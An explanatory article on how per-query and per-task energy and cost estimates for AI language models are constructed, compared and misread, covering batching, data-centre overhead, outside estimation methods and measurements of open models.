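# How per-task energy and cost figures for frontier AI models are built and misused

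## What a per-task figure is made of

A per-task figure is an estimate of the electricity or money needed for an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do one unit of work, such as answering a question, solving a test puzzle or fixing a bug in a program. Most are for large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips in data centres. Companies, universities and bloggers publish per-task figures, and people use them in corporate carbon accounts, forecasts of electricity demand and arguments about whether AI is cheaper than a person. Figures for what sounds like the same activity can differ by a factor of ten or a thousand.

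Training a model is a very large computation that sets the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The trained model then runs each time it answers a request, which is called inference. Most per-task figures cover only inference, though a few add a share of the energy used in development.

### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Developers split text differently, so the same page has different token counts on different models. Providers bill by the token. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

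A query is one prompt and the single response to it, and processing it takes two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a memory cache. In the second, called decode, the model produces one token at a time, computing each from all the text before it, until the answer is complete. Prefill is short but draws a lot of power because it keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Decode draws less power because the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters and cached results from memory, but it continues for hundreds or thousands of steps.

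In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured the energy used to process input and generate output separately on small open models. With efficient serving software, one model took 3.5 seconds and about 1,000 joules to process a prompt of 112,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Each output token used roughly 750 times as much energy as each input token, so generating about 150 tokens would use as much energy as processing the entire prompt.

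That ratio comes from a chip serving one request at a time, whereas commercial servers process many together. The number in progress at once is the batch size. The chip fetches the parameters once per step for the whole batch, so each answer accounts for only a fraction of the energy used to fetch them. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that a larger batch can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, assumes that an output token in a commercial service needs only three times the energy of an input token. Applying the ratio of 750 to a commercial chatbot, or the ratio of 3 to a single machine in a laboratory, would therefore give a very inaccurate estimate.

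Two newer kinds of use, reasoning models and agents, consume many more tokens. A reasoning model writes intermediate tokens, often thousands, before its answer. In tests by Chung and colleagues, problem-solving with reasoning switched on produced 6,988 output tokens on average, against 717 for ordinary conversation. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, lets it run commands and open files, and feeds the results back in. Each call includes the history so far, so input grows much faster than output. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models on 500 real software faults and counted about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as in a multi-turn chat about code.

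The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found the same pattern in eight weeks of his own logs, which he describes in *The real energy use of agentic AI* on The Climate Brink. His 1,138 prompts to Claude Code, a coding agent, led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. Of those tokens, 96% were old context that the model re-read from its cache, and 0.4% were output.

Re-reading text from a cache takes much less work than processing fresh text, and is priced accordingly. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the price of fresh input. A token count alone is therefore a poor guide to energy or money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which engineers removed 38.4% of the tokens that an agent's tools returned to it. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns looking for the missing information.

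### Watts, watt-hours and units of work

A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used at a rate of one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median prompt to Google's Gemini uses 0.24 Wh, and compares this to nine seconds of television. A television that draws 100 watts uses 0.25 Wh in that time.

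The energy used per task depends on both a machine's power draw and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, puts the power draw of a current eight-GPU server at about 12.7 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 11.2. At full load, the server uses 12,700 Wh in an hour, which works out to 0.1 Wh per query if it answers 127,000 queries in that time, or 100 Wh per query if it answers 127.

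The unit of work is just as hard to define. A query, as above, is one prompt and one response. A session is a whole sitting and may include many queries. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* reports energy by the session for both chat and agents. A task is a piece of work with a checkable result, and it may take many queries and several attempts. The word "prompt" causes confusion because a user's prompt leads to one model call in a simple chatbot, but in an agent it can trigger from five to more than fifty, by the estimate of Bistline and colleagues.

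For this reason, Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task is becoming more useful than energy per prompt. He is probably right about agents, but someone has to decide what counts as completed, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for a market report.

### The common form

Nearly every published figure has the same shape:

*energy or money used inside a boundary ÷ number of units of work*

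A per-task figure is total energy or cost divided by the number of tasks. The arithmetic is simple, but people disagree about what to include in each number, and a reader cannot tell from the result alone what was included.

The measurement boundary determines which energy uses or costs are counted in the numerator. A narrow boundary includes only the AI chips. A wider one adds the server's ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the building's cooling and power conversion. Analysts usually account for the building with a multiplier called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.10 means that every 100 Wh of computing takes another 10 Wh of overhead. Bistline and colleagues suggest 1.10 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56 where the provider is unknown,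 while the Sustainable AI Group dashboard defaults to 1.45. Using 1.56 instead of 1.10 raises a figure by about 40%. The boundary also determines which software is counted. A chatbot's reply may involve a model that picks which model should answer and others that screen for harmful content, and a figure for the main model alone leaves them out.

A per-task figure also depends on hardware and load. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's B200 chip with the older H100 at equal response speeds and found that the B200 used 35% less energy per token at the median, with a range from 82% less to 53% more depending on the model and the speed required. Knowing only that a model runs on a newer chip is therefore not enough to determine a correction factor. Load affects the figure through batch size and also through idle time, since a half-empty server spreads its energy use over fewer answers.

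The choice of workload can bias a comparison between models. The Sustainable AI Group dashboard assigns every model the same number of tokens, which isolates energy per token but removes any difference in how much each model writes or re-reads. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on identical tasks. A model could therefore use less energy per token than another model but much more per task.

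A per-task figure also depends on whether it is a mean or a median. A few long or inefficiently served prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy, so the mean is higher than what most prompts use. Elsworth and colleagues report a median for this reason. The median describes a typical prompt fairly, but only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total energy use.

Failed attempts also use resources. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every task. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed by a factor of thirty. Models also generally used more resources on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, apparently because they can't reliably recognize when to give up. A per-attempt figure divides the total cost by the number of runs, while a per-success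 figure should divide that same total, including the cost of failures, by the number of successful runs.

### How far apart the figures lie

Recent estimates for chat are fairly close together. Google's figure is 0.24 Wh, and Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) report a median of 0.31 Wh in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates about 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model. Estimates for long queries are higher. Oviedo and colleagues report a median of 3.9 Wh, and Bistline and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 29 Wh for the most energy-intensive models. Agents use still more energy, with Hausfather's median session at about 600 Wh.

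Dollar figures vary even more widely. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, ARC Prize (2025) reported $0.20 per task for the winner of its competition and $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5. The best-known figure from the earlier version of the test is an estimate of $30,000 for a single puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $4 per task on the mixed set of tests that Artificial Analysis runs, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Some large figures are for a whole benchmark rather than a single task. R&D World gives $26,098 for GPT-6 Astra's standard run on the newer ARC-AGI-3, and $18,817 for a run with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context.

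Most of this spread comes from different definitions and different workloads. For example, Simon Couch estimated that the median session with the agent Hausfather used took only 41 Wh, about a fifteenth of Hausfather's figure. But Couch's session involved 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's around ten million, so their estimates per thousand tokens are close, at 0.07 Wh and 0.06 Wh. This is partly because both assume that re-reading a cached token takes about a tenth of the energy of a fresh one, but the session totals differ because the agent did more work in Hausfather's sessions.

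Energy estimates remain uncertain even when the workload is known. Hausfather applied three published conversion methods to exact token counts, and his total still ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, roughly a factor of two either side of his best estimate of 170. None of the methods rests on a measurement of Claude, because its developer, Anthropic, has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, so all three could be wrong in the same direction. Even so, a factor of two is small compared with the factor of 2,500 between a chat prompt at 0.24 Wh and an agent session at 600 Wh.

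### One log, three figures

In an invented example, a server's AI chips use 6,000 Wh in one hour, and its other processors and memory use 2,000 Wh. The building has a PUE of 1.25, so the server's 8,000 Wh correspond to 10,000 Wh at the building's meter. During that hour, an agent tries to fix 400 software bugs, once each. Each attempt takes three queries, for a total of 1,200. The agent fixes 200 of the bugs.

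| Energy counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, 6,000 Wh | 1,200 queries | 5 Wh per query |
| Everything at the meter, 10,000 Wh | 400 attempts | 25 Wh per attempt |
| Everything at the meter, 10,000 Wh | 200 working repairs | 50 Wh per completed task |

The chip's maker might quote 5 Wh and a customer who pays for working code might quote 50 Wh, and both would be correct. Suppose 1,000 of the queries were short and used 1 Wh each at the chips, while the other 200 were long and used 25 Wh each. The total is still 6,000 Wh and the mean is still 5 Wh, but the median is 1 Wh. Multiplying that median by 1,200 queries gives 1,200 Wh, which is 4,800 Wh less than the chips used.

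## Estimating energy from outside the company

People outside the large AI companies have no server log like the one in the example above. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published how their own models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Customers reach these closed models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the provider's servers. An outsider can count the tokens that come back and time their arrival, but must estimate the rest from hardware specifications, tests on open models (whose parameters anyone can download), or guesswork.

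Every outside estimate multiplies power by time. The difficulty is working out how much of a server's time to assign to one query when the server is answering many at once.

### Counting operations

Alex de Vries published the first widely quoted figure, about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023). He started from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed a 175-billion-parameter model running on Nvidia's A100 chips, with 4,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per query. He then calculated electricity use from the server's maximum power, 800 watts per GPU. Many researchers and news outlets repeated the result, often as "ten times a Google search", although the search figure dates from 2009.

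In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters, the top of its estimated range, with a quarter of them active. That gives 200 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion for a 500-token answer.

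Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed it would need a tenth of a second. But during decode, a chip mostly waits for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed the chip reaches 10% of its peak speed, which raises the time to one second. It put the power at 1,500 watts per chip, including a share of the server and the building, and assumed an average draw of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, this comes to 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

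The 10% is a rough guess, but Epoch AI checked it against market prices. Many companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and competition should keep their prices close to cost. At the going rate of $2 an hour for an H100, a million output tokens would cost about 22 cents if the chips ran at full speed, but the average price was $3.50. If renting chips is nearly the whole cost and sellers make no profit, the chips were running at about 6% of full speed.

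| Assumption | De Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Output tokens per query | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Power per chip | 800 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy per query | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

Most of the tenfold fall between the two estimates comes from correcting the assumed answer length, rather than from a gain in efficiency between 2023 and 2025. Going from 2,000 output tokens to 500 divides the number of operations by four, and the smaller number of active parameters divides it by another 1.75, for a combined factor of seven. The faster chip accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI also mentions that de Vries assumed maximum power while it assumed 70%, but its own power figure per chip is still higher, because an H100 server draws more and the figure includes the building's overhead.

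Even 500 tokens was a cautious assumption, since the average reply in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270 tokens. Epoch AI found that other reasonable assumptions could lower its estimate to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. Long inputs matter more. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 Wh for a query with a 10,000-token document attached and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, although the provider has to process the document only once in a conversation.

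### Dividing power by throughput

Epoch AI's method needs a guess about how hard the chips are working. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft avoid that guess by starting from throughput, the tokens a server produces per second across all its requests, which engineers have measured for open models. Leaving out a factor for future efficiency gains, their equation is:

*energy per query (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ throughput (tokens per second)*

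Dividing an answer's output tokens by the server's throughput gives the seconds of server time the answer accounts for. Multiplying those seconds by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours.

For example, a server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kW and typically uses about 70% of that, or 7.14 kW, when busy. If it produces 2,300 tokens per second, an answer of 300 tokens accounts for 0.13 seconds of its time. That comes to 0.93 kilojoules, or 0.26 Wh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 0.31 Wh. The user waits much longer than 0.13 seconds because the server is writing many other answers at the same time.

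If the same server handles one user at 100 tokens per second, the answer takes three seconds of server time and the estimate rises to about 7 Wh, 23 times as high for the same model, chips and answer. This is a little too high because a server with one user would draw somewhat less than 7.14 kW, but the error is small compared with the effect of throughput.

Dividing power by output speed also gives the energy per token for a home computer. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, uses Apple's measurements of a Mac Studio, which draws about 300 watts at its peak and generates 19.7 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model. That is about 15 joules per token, or 2 Wh for a 500-token answer. The Mac draws a small fraction of a server's power, but all of it goes to one user.

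Oviedo and colleagues ran the equation 10,000 times with varying answer lengths, power draws and PUEs. They took throughput from Nvidia's published tests of five open models and used the three with more than 200 billion parameters as stand-ins for closed frontier models. For ordinary queries, with a median answer of 300 tokens, the median estimate was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long queries, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens, the median estimate was 3.91 Wh, and the middle half ran from 2.15 to 7.05 Wh.

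The figure for long queries is probably too low. Oviedo and colleagues have throughput data only up to about 4,000 output tokens, and they assume constant throughput beyond that point. On a real server, throughput falls as the answer grows, because the chip must reread more cached text for each new token. In their own data, Llama 3.1 405B with short prompts produced 4,572 tokens per second when answers were 2,048 tokens long and 2,911 when they were 4,096. In their main results, they also treat power and throughput as unrelated, although a server that produces more tokens generally draws more power. Linking the two raised the median for long queries by 20%.

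The main analysis also fixes every prompt at 500 tokens and ignores the energy needed to read it. This makes little difference for chat, but with prompts of 5,000 tokens and answers of 500, Llama 3.1 405B ran at only 579 tokens per second. As Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge, the simple equation is therefore a poor fit for coding agents, which read far more than they write.

The 0.31 Wh figure also has a fairly narrow boundary. It covers a busy server and its building but leaves out network switches, spare servers and quiet hours. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for these when they estimate a whole service's consumption. Adding the same percentage to the single-query figure would give about 0.41 Wh.

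### Whether other estimates are 4 to 20 times too high

All eight of the paper's authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI services and benefits if people believe that a query uses little energy. The paper's claim that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high therefore needs careful checking.

The claim rests on a few comparisons. De Vries's 2.9 Wh is about nine times the paper's median. AI Energy Score, a testing project of the companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, measured the equivalent of 1.01 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, against 0.09 Wh in the paper. The two ends of the range come from International Energy Agency estimates of about 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, against the paper's 0.63 Wh, and about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, against 0.06 Wh. According to Oviedo and colleagues, none of the higher figures accounted for batching or for the software that commercial providers use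 to speed up their servers.

The paper makes a convincing case that people who multiplied unbatched figures by the number of ChatGPT users overstated ChatGPT's energy consumption. It uses open models and public data, so anyone can repeat the calculation. University researchers who measured Llama 3.1 405B under efficient serving found about 0.21 Wh per query, less than the paper's own 0.39 Wh, though most such measurements count only the GPUs.

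The size of the overstatement is much less certain. Nvidia's tests measure the throughput of a fully loaded server, and no public data show how close commercial services come to it. If providers achieve half that throughput, the true figures double and the overstatement shrinks to between 2 and 10 times. The claim also applies mainly to older or unbatched estimates. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 0.3 Wh is almost the same as Microsoft's median.

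### Timing the reply

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated energy use from how quickly a model replies, which outsiders can observe. They calculated total response times for 30 models using data from Artificial Analysis, which tests commercial APIs and records the delay before the first token and the speed of the tokens that follow. They then multiplied each response time by the share of a server's power that they attributed to one request, and by the data centre's PUE.

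"How Hungry is AI?" relies on assumptions to estimate each request's share of a server's power. It treats a flagship model of undisclosed size as large and assigns it all eight GPUs in a server. It assumes that the GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their maximum power, that the other components draw half of theirs, and that eight requests share the machine. Each request then accounts for about 650 watts of the server's 10,200-watt maximum. An answer that takes two seconds uses 0.36 Wh, or 0.41 Wh with a PUE of 1.12. The paper's published estimate for a short GPT-4o query is 0.42 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without saying how long that query is.

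The batch size of 8 is the weakest assumption. Jegham and colleagues chose it as a midpoint because most models start replying within a second, which earlier studies associate with batches of 4 to 16. They calculate that going from 4 requests to 8 cuts the energy per query by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43%. A short GPT-4o query would therefore use about 0.76 Wh at a batch size of 4 and 0.24 Wh at 16.

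Response speed cannot show which is right. A user sees the speed of one answer, but energy per token depends on the server's total throughput, which is that speed multiplied by the number of answers in progress. Larger batches save energy but take longer to run, according to a University of Michigan (2026) article on its researchers' work, so speed can fall while throughput rises. For example, a provider might serve eight users at 150 tokens per second each, or 1,200 in total, then raise the batch size to 64, so that each user gets 50 tokens per second and the server produces 3,200. If the power draw stays the same, energy per token falls by more than 60%. But an outsider who still assumes a batch of eight would conclude that it had tripled, because each answer now takes three times as long.

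This may have happened with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models run both on its own servers and on Microsoft's. Jegham and colleagues estimated that a long query to DeepSeek-R1 used 29 Wh on DeepSeek's servers, the high estimate that Watershed's white paper repeats, and 7.4 Wh on Microsoft's. They attribute the difference to DeepSeek's less efficient hardware and data centres. But they assumed the same power draw for both sets of servers, and the PUEs they used, 1.27 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Microsoft, would raise 7.4 Wh only to about 8.4 Wh. Nearly all of the difference between the estimates comes from DeepSeek's slower replies, which could just as well mean that it was serving more people on each machine.

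Reply speed is no better for identifying the chip. GPT-4o mini is smaller than GPT-4o but replied more slowly, and Microsoft's version of it was 47% faster than OpenAI's. Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100 chips. They supported this with a statistical test that found significant differences in energy use, but they had calculated the energy values from reply speeds and assumptions about the chips. The test confirms that the speeds differed, but OpenAI could also have caused that difference by using larger batches.

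### High estimates for GPT-5

The same method produced some of the highest figures for a single response. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, can answer with little reasoning or a great deal. Jegham and colleagues estimated that with minimal reasoning it used 0.67 Wh for a short query and 2.33 Wh for a medium-length one. With high reasoning, their estimates were 17.15 Wh for a medium-length query and an average of 33.8 Wh for a long one. People often quote a slightly higher maximum of about 40 Wh. Epoch AI's separate estimate of almost 40 Wh is for GPT-4o reading a 100,000-token document.

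In this method, extra reasoning raises the energy estimate by lengthening the response time. At about 730 watts per request, including the building's overhead, 33.8 Wh corresponds to a response that takes nearly three minutes. The estimate assumes that the request occupied an eighth of a server for all of that time, including any time spent in a queue. The same response time would give about 19 Wh with a batch size of 16, or about 61 Wh with a batch size of 4.

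Token counts provide a useful check, because providers bill for reasoning tokens and API customers can see how many were used. With the numbers in the worked example above, Microsoft's equation gives 33.8 Wh only for a response of about 33,000 tokens. A response of 10,000 tokens would use about 10 Wh, or somewhat more once the fall in throughput is included. Reasoning raises energy use by a large factor, but a response would use 30 or 40 Wh only if it were extremely long or the server had few other users.

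The methods agree more closely on ordinary chat, but partly by accident, because different answer lengths hide much of their disagreement. Epoch AI estimates 0.3 Wh for 500 output tokens, Microsoft estimates 0.31 Wh for a median of 300, and Jegham and colleagues estimate 0.42 Wh for exactly 300. Per token, the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. The assumptions behind the three estimates imply server throughputs of roughly 4,000, 2,300 and 1,200 tokens per second, respectively.

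### Matching closed models to open ones

In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), the method used for the dashboard described earlier. The group advises companies on the environmental impact of their AI use. Its founders are Sasha Luccioni, a researcher formerly at Hugging Face, and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly at Salesforce.

The group ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on known hardware. It varied the chips, batch sizes and serving software over 2,400 test runs and recorded energy use and performance. For each closed model, it then found the open models with the most similar performance and used their measured power curves to estimate the closed model's energy per token. Saporiti (2026) reports in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that the matching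 relies on speed. The group also calibrates its estimates against the few figures providers have disclosed, so agreement with those figures is not independent evidence that the method works.

The group uses a separate method for Gemini because Google runs it on its own chips, called tensor processing units, and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy use. The group starts from Google's published figure for chip energy and adjusts it using each Gemini model's observed performance, the chips' published power ratings and assumptions about how Google deploys them.

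CLEER estimates that, for the same model, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session more than 100 times as much. These ratios are far below the factor of 2,500 between Google's chat prompt and Hausfather's coding session, partly because a chat session can include many prompts. For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use by a factor of more than 30. More capable versions, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. The group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use.

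Price is a common shortcut for estimating a model's energy use. Wickham calculated the power needed to run Kimi K3, an open model, and extended the result to other models by assuming that environmental impact rises in proportion to price. In about one in five of CLEER's comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use. Price is therefore a reasonable rough guide to which of two models uses more energy, but a one-in-five error rate is too high for choosing between similar models.

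CLEER improves on earlier speed-based methods because it uses energy measurements from many batch sizes instead of just one. It still has to infer from a closed model's speed which of those conditions apply, and a slow reply can come from a large model or a crowded server. A wrong inference changes a model's chat and agent estimates together, so the ratio of 27 between them depends mainly on how many tokens each session involves and how much energy cached text takes. Such an error affects comparisons between companies more. Saporiti reports that Anthropic's models have the highest estimates, which could partly reflect how Anthropic runs its servers.

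The "range" in CLEER's name refers to the uncertainty in each estimate, but the group's headline findings are single multiples with no error range. These multiples support broad conclusions, such as that agents use far more energy than chat, but do not show whether two models with similar estimates really differ. The group calls CLEER a stopgap and plans to replace its estimates with providers' own measurements if providers publish them. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap he hopes any provider who thinks the numbers are wrong will "prove it with some actual data".

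### What outsiders cannot find out

Better testing can reduce some of this uncertainty, but only the provider knows certain facts, such as the number of parameters. EcoLogits, a project that estimates the environmental footprint of AI models, publishes its assumptions about the design of closed models so that others can check them, but they remain assumptions. Even knowing the total number of parameters would not be enough, because energy depends more on how many are active for each token. Mixtral uses more than a quarter of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses about a twentieth.

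The type of chip is also uncertain, and a provider may use several at once. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could have been running GPT-4o on both A100s and H100s in early 2025 and was likely to add newer chips later. An estimate that is right for one group of servers can be wrong for another, and a provider can move a model between them without telling anyone.

Server load changes by the hour. Oviedo and colleagues assume that demand swings between 50% and 100% of capacity over a day, and that an idle server still draws 2.7 kW, about a quarter of its maximum. Someone testing at a quiet time may get fast replies from servers that are using a lot of energy per answer. Repeating the test at different hours would show that speed varies, but not how many other people were using the same servers.

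Routing is the hardest factor to observe in a consumer app. GPT-5 introduced a system that automatically sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Estimates from Jegham and colleagues for medium-length queries give an average of about 3.8 Wh if one query in ten received high reasoning and the rest minimal reasoning, and about 9.7 Wh if half received high reasoning. An outsider can test both settings through the API, but only OpenAI knows how often its app uses each one.

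## Measuring open models, and what reasoning adds

Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model and meter its electricity. This removes most of the unknowns described in the last section, because the tester knows the model's size, the hardware, the number of simultaneous requests and the length of every answer. But the tester also has to choose most of these, and the choices can change the result more than tenfold.

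### From a power sensor to a figure per query

Nvidia's GPUs contain sensors that report how many watts the board is drawing. A program reads the sensor at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval, and adds up the results to get the energy used. The tester sums this over all the chips in use and divides by the number of requests or tokens.

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, measured energy use on a single consumer graphics card. They read the power sensor twice a second and multiplied the average power by the duration of each answer. The smallest model drew 63 watts on average and took about 1.6 seconds per prompt, which comes to 99 joules, or 0.027 Wh. The sensor takes only three or four readings in that time, so the figure for any one prompt is rough, but the published result is an average over 45 prompts.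 The ML.ENERGY Newsletter warns that GPU energy is hard to measure accurately when workloads are short or trials run back to back.

On a busy server, a sensor cannot separate one request's energy use from that of the others in its batch, so testers measure a long stretch of steady load. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) kept more requests queued than the server could accept, to keep its batch full. They discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the batch was filling up or emptying.

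The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which Chung and colleagues run at the University of Michigan, also measures energy only under steady load. It divides the energy used by the number of tokens generated, then multiplies by the length of an answer. For example, the open model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation. Its answers averaged 627 tokens, so an average answer used about 95 joules, or 0.026 Wh.

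Most of these figures count only the GPUs, but the total energy used by Google's service is about 1.7 times that of its active chips, according to Google's own figures. Even a small change in what is counted can reverse a comparison. Yang and Armour found that the GB10, a small desktop machine from Nvidia, used 39% less energy than a workstation card when they counted only the GB10's GPU, but 3% more when they counted its whole chip package, including the processor cores and memory. The second comparison is probably fairer, because the workstation card's sensor already includes its memory.

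### One request at a time, or a full server

Two public tests of open models handle batch size differently. AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, putting 1,000 prompts through each model ten times on H100 chips. It uses 16-bit numbers for text models and bases its scores on GPU energy alone. Each model gets one to five stars relative to others in its size class. ML.ENERGY uses the kind of software that commercial services run and tests a range of batch sizes. Its January 2026 study covers 46 models in 1,858 configurations, and many of its comparisons use whichever configuration needed the least energy.

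The published results for Llama 3.1 70B are 1.72 Wh per query from AI Energy Score and 0.04 Wh from ML.ENERGY, a 43-fold difference. Both tests used 16-bit numbers. AI Energy Score's leaderboard lists the higher figure under Llama 3 70B, the previous version, but the two models are the same size. Oviedo and colleagues, who made the comparison, also cite a separate measurement of 0.08 Wh under production-like conditions, so production-like tests can differ from each other by a factor of two.

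Batch size explains much of the gap. Yang and Armour reran seven configurations on a server with eight H100s, handling one request at a time. Throughput fell by a factor of 11, but power fell by a factor of only 1.5 because a lightly loaded chip still draws a lot of electricity. Energy per token rose by a factor of 6.6 on average, with a range from 2.9 to 18.5.

Even the top of that range is well below 43. AI Energy Score's other results suggest a further cause. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.017 Wh per query, about a hundredth of the 70B model's figure, although it has a ninth of the parameters and both ran at batch size 1. Several models with 27 to 34 billion parameters used only 0.05 to 0.06 Wh. Energy use jumps between models that fit in one H100's memory and models that need several chips. A likely explanation is that all the chips draw power while they wait for data or for each other, but the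 leaderboard does not list answer lengths, which may also have differed.

Serving software also has a large effect on energy use. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B first with a standard research library that handled requests one at a time, then with Hugging Face's production server, which batches them. Energy per request fell from 0.12 Wh to 0.0096 Wh, a factor of 12.5.

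They also report a 100-fold saving when requests arrived exactly half a second apart, but this is hard to reconcile with their own data. They say an idle GPU draws around 120 watts, so it should use at least 60 joules in the half second between requests. The reported figure, 0.0011 Wh, is only 4 joules.

Their unbatched result of 0.12 Wh is also seven times AI Energy Score's figure for a model of the same name and size. Their prompts averaged about 1,200 tokens, compared with 370 for AI Energy Score, and they counted the server's processor and memory as well as its GPU. Fixing the batch size at 1 makes models easier to compare within one test, but results from different tests still aren't comparable.

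### The International Energy Agency's estimates

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose statistics and forecasts many governments use, also relied on unbatched figures. According to Oviedo and colleagues, the IEA's 2025 estimates of energy per query, mentioned earlier, rested on assumptions similar to AI Energy Score's. Measuring without batching suits a comparison between models, but the IEA's estimates were meant to show how much energy a query uses.

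The claim of a 20-fold overstatement comes from comparing the IEA's 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B with Oviedo and colleagues' own estimate. ML.ENERGY measured 0.11 Wh for that model, with both figures adjusted for 8-bit numbers, so the overstatement is closer to 11-fold when compared with a measurement.

The IEA's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 2.25 Wh, shows why it matters what kind of query a figure describes. It is probably too high for a short reply from a busy server. But R1 is a reasoning model, and on ML.ENERGY's problem-solving task it wrote 11,287 tokens on average and used 7.45 Wh on newer B200 chips, more than three times the IEA's estimate.

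### Precision, chips and answer length

A provider can store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits or round it to 8. Rounding halves the data the chip has to fetch, which should save energy. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit versions on full servers and found that the 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, while their scores barely changed.

The saving disappears when the server is lightly loaded. Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, with a median increase of 30%. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12, with a median saving of 11%. Eight-bit models need extra conversion steps, so they save energy only when the chip has enough other work. Delavande and colleagues tested an older 8-bit method on single requests and found that it used two to three times as much energy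 as 32-bit numbers while the model was writing its answer.

The measurements above undermine a correction used in the debate over AI Energy Score. To compare the 1.72 Wh figure with 8-bit servers, Oviedo and colleagues divided it by 1.7, the average throughput gain that Nvidia reports for 8-bit numbers, and got the 1.01 Wh given in the last section. But an unbatched test would probably not have shown that gain, and the measurements suggest that using 8-bit numbers could even have increased energy use.

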